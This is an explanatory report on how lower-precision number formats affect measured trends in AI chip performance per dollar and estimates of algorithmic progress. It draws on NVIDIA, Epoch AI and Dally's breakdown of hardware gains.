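# How lower-precision arithmetic is counted in AI hardware trends and algorithmic progress estimates

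## What do FLOP per dollar, number precision and effective compute mean?

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to represent each number. AI developers used to train their models mostly with 32-bit numbers, but they have since moved to 16 bits and then to 8, and some now train with 4. Chips do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so the move has made training cheaper, but it has also made progress in AI harder to account for. Forecasters usually break that progress into the money developers spend on computing, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. A gain from shorter numbers needs both a chip that supports them and a training method that tolerates them, so it isn't obvious whether to count it as more operations per dollar or as more efficient algorithms.

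When NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100 chip, for example, it reported that the chip's new 8-bit format halved storage and doubled throughput compared with 16-bit formats. Independent benchmarks in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that 8-bit arithmetic ran at nearly twice the 16-bit speed. Developers have to adapt their software to get this speed-up, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to redesign its training code. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company moved most of its matrix multiplications to 8 bits, which in theory doubles their speed, and kept 16 or 32 bits for the parts of the model that are sensitive to rounding. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), says the company's infrastructure and algorithm teams worked on this together. They first tested the scheme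 on two smaller models and measured a relative accuracy loss below 0.25% against 16-bit training.

Suppose a hardware analyst reads the specification sheet and records that the new chip performs twice as many operations per dollar. The developer compares its training bill before and after the rewrite and records that a better training method has halved the cost. Both have recorded the same doubling. A forecaster who multiplies hardware progress by algorithmic progress might then count it twice, once or not at all, depending on how each kind of progress was measured.

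### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the rest hold the mantissa, which supplies the digits. *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul* (2024) gives the standard rule, which in slightly rearranged form is:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa fraction)

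The bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. With k exponent bits, it equals 2^(k−1) − 1. (Zero and very small numbers follow a slightly different rule.) In an 8-bit format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, the bias is 7. The pattern 0 1001 101 has a stored exponent of 9 and a mantissa fraction of 5/8, so it represents 2^(9−7) × 1.625 = 6.5. The next number up is 7, so a chip storing 6.6 in this format rounds it to 6.5.

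A number format is a layout of these bits. The table shows the common formats and how 6.6 is stored in each. Every floating-point format also uses one bit for the sign.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | 6.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 6.5999999 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 6.6015625 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 6.59375 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
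| INT8 | 8 | none | none (whole numbers) | 7 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but trade off range and precision differently. Google designed BF16 for its TPU AI chips and gave it the same exponent size as FP32, so it covers nearly the same range of values. Its mantissa is shorter than FP16's, which makes it less precise. In *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (2020), the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham puts BF16 at about three decimal digits and FP16 at about four, and notes that 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive BF16 numbers. Wang and Kanwar report in *BFloat16* (2019) that, in Google's experience, neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa.

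FP8 comes in two versions for the same reason. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for a model's weights (its learned parameters) and activations (the intermediate values it computes). For gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, it recommends E5M2, which has more range but fewer digits. INT8 has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced. They are the whole numbers from −128 to 127, which software multiplies by a scale factor to fit the data.

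FP4, a 4-bit format, can represent only zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus the negatives. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, explains that hardware makes this usable by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the whole block to fit the available values. The MXFP4 format uses one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, while NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses one for every 16 and makes the scale itself more precise. Including its share of the scale, an NVFP4 number takes about 4.5 bits.

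### Why shorter numbers run faster

Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which means multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the products. An n-bit integer multiplier needs roughly n² adders and logic gates (*Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit*, 2021), so one 16-bit multiplier takes about as much silicon as four 8-bit ones. In floating point, the multiplier's size depends on the width of the mantissa. Wang and Kanwar put a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one. This roughly fits the square rule, since the mantissas are 8, 11 and 24 bits wide, including the leading 1 that the formats don't store, and their squares are 64, 121 and 576.

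On most chips, halving the bits only doubles the speed, rather than quadrupling it as that logic implies. This is presumably partly because multipliers make up only part of the chip. Chips also have to add up the products, for instance, and generally do so at higher precision. Google's TPUs multiply in BF16 and accumulate in FP32. The ratio is also partly a design choice. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, 8-bit formats run at twice the BF16 rate, but the 4-bit rate is four times BF16 on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

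Shorter numbers also save memory. Halving the bits per number halves the data a chip has to store and to fetch before it can multiply. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), gives formulas for the time spent on arithmetic and on moving data. Multiplying a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix takes about 2BDF operations in any format, or 128 billion if B = 1,000 and D = F = 8,000. On Google's TPU v5e chip, the arithmetic would take at least 0.65 milliseconds in BF16 and 0.32 in INT8. Moving the data takes about 0.20 milliseconds in BF16 and 0.10 in INT8. Since both times halve, the whole job runs about twice as fast. If only the arithmetic had sped up, memory would eventually have become the bottleneck.

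### FLOP, peak performance and utilisation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. INT8 operations are not strictly FLOP, but analysts often count them alongside. In the matrix example, switching from 16 to 8 bits changes the time taken but not the number of operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, regardless of bit width. A count that gives every operation the same weight is a count of nominal FLOP.

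Peak performance is the highest rate listed on a chip's specification sheet, and it varies with number format. NVIDIA's launch figures for the H100 were 60 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, 1,000 trillion in FP16 or BF16, and 2,000 trillion in FP8. The jump from FP32 to 16 bits comes more from tensor cores than from the lower precision. Tensor cores are units built solely for matrix multiplication, which they do much faster than a chip's general-purpose circuits. Without them, the H100's FP16 rate was 120 trillion FLOP/s, twice the FP32 figure.

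NVIDIA's specification sheet also lists rates twice as high as these, which apply only when the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern that the hardware can skip. How To Scale Your Model advises readers to halve such figures. The halved figures are called dense rates, and they are the ones that matter for ordinary training.

No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and runs crash and restart. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a run achieves. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, gives a typical range of 20% to 70% for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run near the bottom of that range, with utilisation of 21% in steady operation and an average of 18% when the slow warm-up after restarts is included.

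Practice varies on which peak to divide by when calculating utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation of LLM Training* (2026) uses the peak for the precision of the run, whereas the benchmark *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always uses the BF16 peak. The choice makes no difference for a BF16 run, but an FP8 run that gets 600 trillion FLOP/s out of each H100 has a utilisation of 30% against the FP8 peak and 60% against the BF16 peak. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the number format of the peak is given.

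### From dollars to effective compute

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, after adjusting for inflation. To calculate it, Epoch AI spreads a chip's release price over two years of use, or uses cloud rental prices if there is no release price. Suppose a chip with the H100's speeds costs $30,000. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so at peak performance each dollar buys roughly 0.13 × 10^18 operations in FP32, 2.1 × 10^18 in BF16 and 4.2 × 10^18 in FP8. Because the same chip at the same price gives a different result in each format, an analyst has to choose a format before calculating price-performance.

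Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model of a certain quality took 10^24 FLOP to train two years ago and takes 2.5 × 10^23 today, algorithms have become four times as efficient. A 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" instead, because better training data also lowers the compute a model needs and may account for most of the gain.

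Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, so in the example a run of 10^24 FLOP today counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, framed it as how much more compute developers would have needed to reach today's results by simply scaling up the old models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that effective compute is a relative measure, which can only be defined against a reference model and a yardstick such as test loss (the model's prediction error on text it has not seen).

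The full chain runs from money to performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write it as two functions, where hardware turns dollars into operations and algorithms turn operations into performance. To get from there to a simple product takes one assumption, that a better algorithm does the same thing as having A times more compute with the old one. Then performance depends only on

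effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the number of operations, and multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency, A, gives effective compute. An operation must mean the same thing in the price-performance figure and in effective compute. If the price-performance figure uses peak rates, the product must also be multiplied by utilisation, which doesn't affect growth calculations as long as it stays constant. If spending triples in a year, price-performance doubles and algorithms need half the compute for the same result, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

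The assumption behind A is rough because some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, so no single multiplier describes them. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that doing so leaves out many important features of algorithmic progress.

Forecasters accept this because the product is much easier to project than AI capability itself. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) regard the step from compute to capability as the hard part of forecasting. They consider compute growth more tractable because all three factors have grown fairly steadily for a decade or more and each can be extrapolated from its own data. Treating the factors separately also lets a forecaster ask what happens if one stalls. Genewein and colleagues do this for investment and find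 that better hardware and algorithms alone would still make a fixed AI workload much cheaper over time.

The split requires deciding which factor each improvement belongs to. Pilz and colleagues can avoid this decision when they measure directly from dollars to performance, which they note captures advances that depend on hardware and software together, such as the move from FP32 to 16-bit and 8-bit tensor cores. According to Epoch AI, such advances begin when researchers experiment with shorter numbers and get a modest benefit on existing chips. Manufacturers then build chips around the new formats, and the benefit grows.

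## How much of the measured progress in chips comes from using fewer bits?

NVIDIA launched the A100 chip in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The table compares their peak performance in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The A100 figures come from *Deep Learning Hardware* (2022), a slide deck by Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, and the H100 figures from Epoch AI.

| Format | A100 | H100 | Gain |
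|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 312 | 990 | 3.2× |
| 8-bit on both | 624 | 1,980 | 3.2× |
| 16-bit on the A100, 8-bit on the H100 | 312 | 1,980 | 6.3× |

The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 at both 16 bits and 8 bits. Comparing the H100 at 8 bits with the A100 at 16 bits gives a ratio of 6.3. One argument for this comparison is that the A100's 8-bit format was an integer format (INT8), whereas the H100 has a floating-point one (FP8), which DeepSeek later used for training. The chips came out about 2.3 years apart, so speed grew 63% a year by the first measure and 120% by the second.

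A fixed-format series measures every chip in the same number format, and would record the 3.2-fold gain. A lowest-precision series measures each chip in the format with the fewest bits it supports. Taken literally, that rule would give a gain of only 1.6, not 6.3, because the A100 also has a 4-bit integer mode, which Dally lists at 1,248 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA's figures for the H100 go no lower than 8 bits. In practice, analysts who let the format vary tend to pick the one they think people will use on each chip, which takes some judgement.

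The best-known trend of this kind is Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines the version that NVIDIA presented in 2024. That version runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity. This is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. Epoch AI lists the B200 at about 2,200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity, which makes the gain 116-fold, or 81% a year. Of the ninefold difference between the two gains, sparsity accounts for a factor of two and the move to 4-bit numbers for a factor of about four and a half.

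Del Sozzo and colleagues think Huang's law is a questionable way to describe past progress and a wrong way to predict future progress, because bit widths can't keep falling. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. Anyone who extends the 138% trend for another decade assumes several halvings that can't happen.

The choice of format can also change figures that policymakers use. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if it exported none. The figure depends on whether the institute counted NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in FP8 or FP4. Some surveys mix formats within a chart. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) usually plots each processor in the format that gives its best inference performance, which for most of them is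 INT8 or a 16-bit format.

### Trends that hold the format fixed

Epoch AI's older hardware series hold the number format fixed, mostly at FP32. In 2022, Epoch AI collected prices and FP32 speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 91 GPUs that also had FP16 speeds, FP16 FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.30 years (95% confidence interval: 1.69 to 3.62 years). This interval was too wide to distinguish the two trends, so Epoch AI did the rest of its analysis in FP32, where it had the most chips.

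Asya Bergal's earlier estimates, from 2019, were quite different, with doubling times of 4.4 years in FP32, 3.0 years in FP16, and 1.8 years in FP16 when the chip fuses each multiplication with an addition. If they were right, the growth rate would depend greatly on the number format. Epoch AI pointed out that Bergal had tracked only the best chip at each date, which left nine data points, and considered that too few to trust.

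In the 2023 study of 47 AI accelerators cited in the previous section for utilisation, Epoch AI also used FP32 for its trends. It found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years (interval 1.6 to 2.9), based on the 33 chips for which it had prices. It gave no growth rates for low-precision formats on tensor cores because it had figures for only eight chips in 16-bit and ten in INT8. It also warned that FP32 figures are biased against specialised AI chips, because they don't measure the circuits that make those chips good at AI.

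By then FP32 was already out of date as a measure of training. A reader asked why Epoch used it when all the big runs of the previous two years seemed to be in 16-bit. Epoch replied that more data was available for FP32, which made the trends easier to study. From memory, it put the difference between the formats at about 15-fold, but it warned against simply multiplying its best price-performance figure by 15, because developers also choose chips for raw speed and networking.

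Epoch AI later added a 16-bit series. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, with a similar trend in 32-bit. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, reports growth of about 30% a year in performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculated the price of a chip by dividing the price of an eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight and adjusting for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Epoch AI's per-dollar rate as 30% in both 16-bit and 32-bit, so the rate doesn't seem to depend on which format is used.

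Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) still uses FP32, though it notes that training usually runs in faster, lower-precision formats. Epoch AI has switched its headline figure from FP32 to bit-operations, which weight each operation by its bit width. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar, measured this way, has grown 49% a year since 2023.

The table puts the fixed-format series together, with doubling times converted to annual growth.

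| Series | Chips | Format | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, per dollar | 470 GPUs | FP32 | 33% |
| Epoch AI 2022, per dollar | 91 GPUs | FP16 | 35% |
| Epoch AI 2023, per dollar | 33 AI chips | FP32 | 39% |
| Rahman, speed | AI chips | FP16, mostly without tensor cores | 36% |
| Rahman, per dollar | leading data-centre GPUs | 16-bit or 32-bit | about 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, speed | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | FP16, with tensor cores | 62% |
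| Del Sozzo and colleagues, per dollar | about two-thirds of the 102 | FP16, with tensor cores | 41% |

The gap between 36% and 62% comes mainly from tensor cores and from the choice of chips. Epoch AI treats tensor-core speeds as a separate category, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core figure as soon as a chip has one. They argue that the two kinds of circuit compete for the same space on the chip, so an analyst should look at them together. They also restrict themselves to NVIDIA's data-centre chips, on the grounds that these are what most AI developers buy. (Their per-dollar figure uses prices without an inflation adjustment, which makes it slightly lower than it would otherwise be.)

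For training, the tensor-core speed is the relevant figure, but the FP16 series in Epoch AI's current chip data uses it for some chips and not others. The series lists the A100 at 78 trillion FLOP/s and the H100 at 130 trillion, a 1.7-fold gain, while the gain on tensor cores was 3.2-fold. For the B200, the series lists the tensor-core speed of 2,200 trillion FLOP/s, so the chip appears to be 17 times as fast as the H100, although it is only 2.2 times as fast when both are measured on tensor cores.

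Even a series restricted to one number format can include some gain from lower precision. Chips before 2016 had no FP16 hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use those chips' FP32 speeds in their FP16 series. That series therefore includes the benefit of going from 32 bits to 16. From 2020, their FP32 series uses NVIDIA's TF32 format, which tensor cores use for 32-bit data but which has only 19 bits despite its name.

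### Does the choice of fixed format matter?

Epoch AI's 2022 result suggests that it doesn't, at least for growth rates. If every chip ran 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit, both formats would show the same growth and differ only in level. More generally, the growth of 16-bit speed is the growth of 32-bit speed multiplied by the growth in the ratio between them. Epoch AI's chip data show that on NVIDIA's main AI chips this ratio has risen a lot (speeds in trillions of FLOP/s):

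| Chip | Year | FP32, general-purpose circuits | 16-bit, tensor cores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | 7.5 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 31 |

Between the V100 and Blackwell Ultra, FP32 speed grew about 22% a year and 16-bit tensor speed about 45%, so an FP32 series would miss half of the annual growth in these chips' training performance. The difference didn't show up in Epoch AI's early data, which is unsurprising because that data ended in 2021 and covered hundreds of ordinary graphics cards.

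The same thing may now be happening between 16-bit and 4-bit. NVIDIA's slides for Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, put Blackwell Ultra at 15,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second, 50% more than the GB200. Both chips run 16-bit arithmetic at 2,500 trillion operations per second, so a 16-bit series shows no progress between them. The 50% gain appears only in a 4-bit series, and it comes from NVIDIA's work on the 4-bit circuits, not from a change of format.

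Number format can even change which chip looks like better value. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the best FP32 price-performance of any chip in the data, at 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. But in INT4, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon, because it has tensor cores for low-precision arithmetic. INT4 is an extreme case, as few developers would have trained a model in it in 2023. The RTX 4090 also has a larger speed advantage at 16 bits than in FP32. In Epoch AI's chip data, it is 2.7 times as fast as the Radeon at 16 bits and 1.4 times as fast in FP32, so it would be better value at 16 bits unless it cost more than 2.7 times as much.

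### How much faster is the same chip with fewer bits?

Comparing formats on the same chip removes the effect of newer factories and bigger chips. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI divided each chip's speed in low-precision formats by its FP32 speed. It left out chips that ran no faster in the low-precision format, assuming they lacked dedicated hardware for it.

| Format | Average speed relative to FP32 | H100 |
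|---|---|---|
| TF32 (19-bit), tensor cores | about 5× | about 7× |
| FP16, tensor cores | about 8× | about 15× |
| INT8, tensor cores | about 13× | about 30× |
| INT4, tensor cores | about 18× | not listed |

FP32 speed doubles every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate. The averages are rough because few chips had published figures in each format. Epoch AI rounds the FP16 gain to tenfold in its summary but reports eightfold in the body of the study.

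As the H100's launch figures showed, much of the jump comes from tensor cores. The chip's thirtyfold gain from FP32 to 8-bit splits into

30 ≈ 2 (32 to 16 bits) × 7.4 (tensor cores) × 2 (16 to 8 bits)

Fewer bits account for only a factor of four of the gain. Epoch AI similarly says that the H100's designers probably optimised it for low-precision formats, adding to the speedup from fewer bits.

Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their trends because they expected speed to double each time the number of bits halved, though they note that FP4 on Blackwell Ultra is an exception.

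### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

The most quoted estimate of precision's contribution comes from NVIDIA. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Dally, in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), showed that the inference performance of a single NVIDIA chip had risen a thousandfold in ten years. His chart begins with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second, and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations, with sparsity. He split the gain into four causes:

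- Number representation, meaning the move from FP32 to FP16 and then to 8 bits, gave about 16×.
- Complex instructions, which do many multiplications and additions at once, gave about 12.5×.
- Better manufacturing processes, from 28 nanometres to 5, gave about 2.5×.
- Sparsity gave about 2×.

These four factors multiply to 1,000, so the natural way to compare them is to count doublings. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and the factor of 16 from number representation is four of them, or 40% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Complex instructions account for 37%, manufacturing for 13% and sparsity for 10%. Averaged over ten years, number representation multiplied performance by 16^(1/10), or about 1.32, each year, while all four factors together almost exactly doubled it.

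NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a write-up of the talk, lists number representation as the largest gain. Dally extended the estimate in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). By then, performance per GPU had risen about 5,000-fold in twelve years, with the newest Blackwell chips measured in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. He attributed 32× to number representation, 3× to manufacturing and 2× to sparsity. Another 2× came from putting two pieces of silicon in one package and counting them as one GPU, which he admitted was a bit of a cheat. That leaves about 13× for complex instructions, much as before. Number representation accounts for 41% of the gain, or a factor of 1.33 a year, so the move to 4 bits kept its contribution growing at about the same pace.

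In the same lecture, Dally attributed these large factors to the square rule for multipliers, under which halving the number of bits gives a fourfold gain. Two halvings give the factor of 16 in the earlier breakdown. The later figure of 32 fits less well, because he said that going from 8 bits to 4 brought almost another fourfold gain, which would take the total to nearly 64.

### Why precision's share is uncertain

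By the H100's published speeds, two halvings of the bits give only 4×, a quarter of what Dally credits to number representation. One can use the published speeds to split his thousandfold gain in another way. According to Epoch AI's data, the H100 runs FP32 at 67 trillion FLOP/s on its general-purpose circuits, 17 times as fast as the K20X. The rest follows from the H100's own speeds in different formats:

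1,000 ≈ 17 (FP32 speed) × 4 (fewer bits) × 7.4 (tensor cores) × 2 (sparsity)

The factor of 17 in ten years is about 33% a year, close to the growth in Epoch AI's FP32 series. It is much larger than the factor of 2.5 that Dally attributes to manufacturing. Some of it must come from higher power consumption, since the H100 draws 700 watts and Dally lists the 2012 chip at 300. His four causes account for the whole gain without including power, so some of its effect is presumably counted in the factors for number representation and complex instructions.

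It is harder to say how much of the tensor-core factor comes from using fewer bits. Tensor cores are the hardware behind Dally's complex instructions, and NVIDIA built them mainly for low-precision formats. The first generation, in 2017, worked only on FP16 inputs. NVIDIA would have had much less reason to build tensor cores without low-precision formats, which would themselves have brought much less speed without that hardware.

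Dally's own energy figures show how strongly the two depend on each other. For a chip at its power limit, energy per operation determines speed. His slides put the overhead of one instruction (fetching it, decoding it and fetching its inputs) at 30 picojoules, on an older 45-nanometre process. A multiplication and an addition together cost 4.6 picojoules in FP32 and 1.5 in FP16. The matrix instruction on the first tensor cores does 64 such pairs at once, so it pays the overhead once instead of 64 times. The energy for 64 pairs, in picojoules, is then:

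| | 64 separate instructions | One matrix instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2,214 | 324 |
| FP16 | 2,016 | 126 |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right cuts the energy by a factor of 17.6. If the designer shortens the numbers first, that step saves hardly anything, a factor of 1.1, because nearly all the energy goes on overhead. The matrix instruction then gets credit for a factor of 16. If the designer adds the matrix instruction first, it gets 6.8 and the shorter numbers get 2.6. Both accounts are correct, and nothing in the data favours one order over the other. (The top right cell is hypothetical, as NVIDIA's tensor cores handle 32-bit data in TF32. The calculation also assumes that the overhead is the same in every case, whereas a real FP32 matrix instruction would have more data to fetch.)

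The plausible range for precision's share of the thousandfold gain is therefore wide. The low end counts only the doubling in performance each time the number of bits is halved. An analyst who treats tensor cores as part of the move to low precision would reach the high end, crediting that move with the full thirtyfold jump between FP32 and 8-bit.

| Way of counting | Gain from fewer bits | Share of the doublings | Factor per year |
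|---|---|---|---|
| Speed ratios, tensor cores counted separately | 4× | 20% | 1.15 |
| Dally's breakdown | 16× | 40% | 1.32 |
| Speed ratios, tensor cores included | 30× | 49% | 1.40 |

Dally's 40% is a reasonable central figure, but it is an engineer's rounded attribution, and one could defend half as much.

Dally's chart is also a poor guide for forecasts of training because he was describing inference. The structured sparsity in the chart doesn't apply to ordinary training, and a developer who stays at 16 bits gets only one of the two halvings in bit width. At 16 bits, an H100 delivers 990 trillion FLOP/s, about 250 times the speed of the K20X in FP32. One halving accounts for a factor of two by the speed ratios and four by Dally's square rule, or 13% to 25% of that gain on a log scale.

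The other problem is that his figures are per chip, not per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of NVIDIA's top data-centre chips rose 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, prices rise nearly eightfold in a decade, and a thousandfold gain per chip becomes about 130-fold per dollar. An H100 costs the same whichever format its owner uses, so the higher price doesn't shrink the factor of 16. Precision would then account for 57% of the gain per dollar on Dally's numbers, and 28% if we attribute only the factor of four to shorter numbers.

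## How do estimates of algorithmic progress treat precision?

Some estimates of algorithmic progress count the operations needed to train a model to a given standard, and others measure the money or time. Hernandez and Brown give an example of each. They found that the FLOP needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, had fallen tenfold in about four years. In a public contest called DawnBench, entrants cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in much less time. Dollar costs fall with better algorithms, but also with faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, discusses two other estimates based on money, the "compute multipliers" that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expresses in dollars, and one that Hans Gundlach and colleagues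 derived from the falling price of AI models.

Lower-precision arithmetic makes training faster and cheaper, so estimates of algorithmic progress based on time or dollars include the gain. Estimates based on operation counts exclude it, because the chip does the same operations, only faster. However, if rounding errors make the model slightly worse, the developer needs more operations to reach the same standard, and an estimate based on operation counts will make algorithms appear to have become less efficient.

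### How Epoch AI counts operations

Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere take many of their training-compute figures from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which records nominal FLOP. According to the database's documentation, Epoch AI applies no multiplier for precision, so an FP32 operation counts the same as one in FP16 or BF16. For older models trained with integer arithmetic, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead.

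Epoch AI prefers to work out the count from the model's design. For most models the formula is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and for a language model the examples are tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each example. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in use count.

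Epoch AI's worked example is the training compute of the original Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. A forward pass took about 310 million FLOP per token, and training used 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens. Multiplying these figures, then tripling the result to include the backward pass, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, regardless of the number format.

For many models, developers don't publish enough detail to do this. Epoch AI then starts from the hardware:

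training FLOP = chip-time × peak performance × utilisation

The number format matters here, because it determines the peak. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, but the company didn't give the format. Epoch AI assumed FP16, since a major company was training the model in 2020. On the V100's tensor cores that means a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the estimate is:

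2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

### What happens if the format is wrong

If OpenAI had trained ImageGPT in FP32 on the V100's general-purpose circuits, the peak would have been about 16 trillion FLOP/s, and the same calculation would give 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, an eighth as much. The real error would probably be smaller, because a chip spends less of its time waiting for data when its arithmetic is slower, so utilisation would have been higher than 0.3.

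Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one V100. Its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used tensor cores, which Epoch AI says could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. At the peak performance and utilisation in the ImageGPT example, a V100-week comes to 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and a quarter of that is 5.7 × 10^18. The factor of four is larger than the uncertainty from utilisation, which for language models is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Epoch AI considers an estimate good to within a factor of three if utilisation is the only uncertainty, but says that further doubts, such as those about MedBERT, can widen the range to a factor of ten.

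When a paper doesn't state the number format, its date can help identify it, since most developers used FP32 before 2019. Epoch AI now uses a language model to sort the entries by format, which got 4% wrong in a test on 192 models. Reported utilisation can also cause errors, since multiplying a figure based on the BF16 peak by the FP8 peak doubles the estimated number of operations.

An error in a new model's operation count shifts measured algorithmic progress in the opposite direction, so an undercount makes progress look too fast. Suppose an analyst working from chip-time assumes that a new model trained in BF16, and calculates that it needed 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match an older model that took 10^24, a fourfold gain in efficiency. If the new run actually used FP8 at the same utilisation, it performed 5 × 10^23 operations, and the gain is only twofold. Undercounting the older model's operations,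 for example by mistaking an early FP16 run for an FP32 one, makes progress since then look too slow.

Wrongly assuming that a model was trained in BF16 does not distort a forecast of effective compute if the hardware factor also assumes BF16. Suppose new chips perform twice as many operations per dollar as old chips when both run in BF16, and four times as many when the new chips run in FP8. An analyst who assumes BF16 for both factors multiplies a hardware gain of 2 by an algorithmic gain of 4. One who correctly assumes FP8 multiplies 4 by 2. Both get 8, the factor by which the cost of training the model has fallen. But an analyst who takes the hardware gain from an FP8 series and the algorithmic gain from an estimate that assumes BF16 multiplies 4 by 4 and gets 16.

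Mistakes like this distort estimates most when comparing a few models over a short time. If the compute needed for some level of performance halves every year, it falls fourfold in two years. An analyst who undercounts the last run's compute by half will find an eightfold fall and conclude that the halving time is eight months. Epoch AI, in its 2026 newsletter essay on software progress, notes that many estimates rest on a handful of models. Published estimates for language models, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, so format errors are a small part of the overall uncertainty.

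### Early estimates from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown trained the models themselves, so they didn't have to guess the number format. They took open-source versions of image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the boom in neural networks. They used a software library to count the FLOP per image, then multiplied that by the number of images processed in training. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months.

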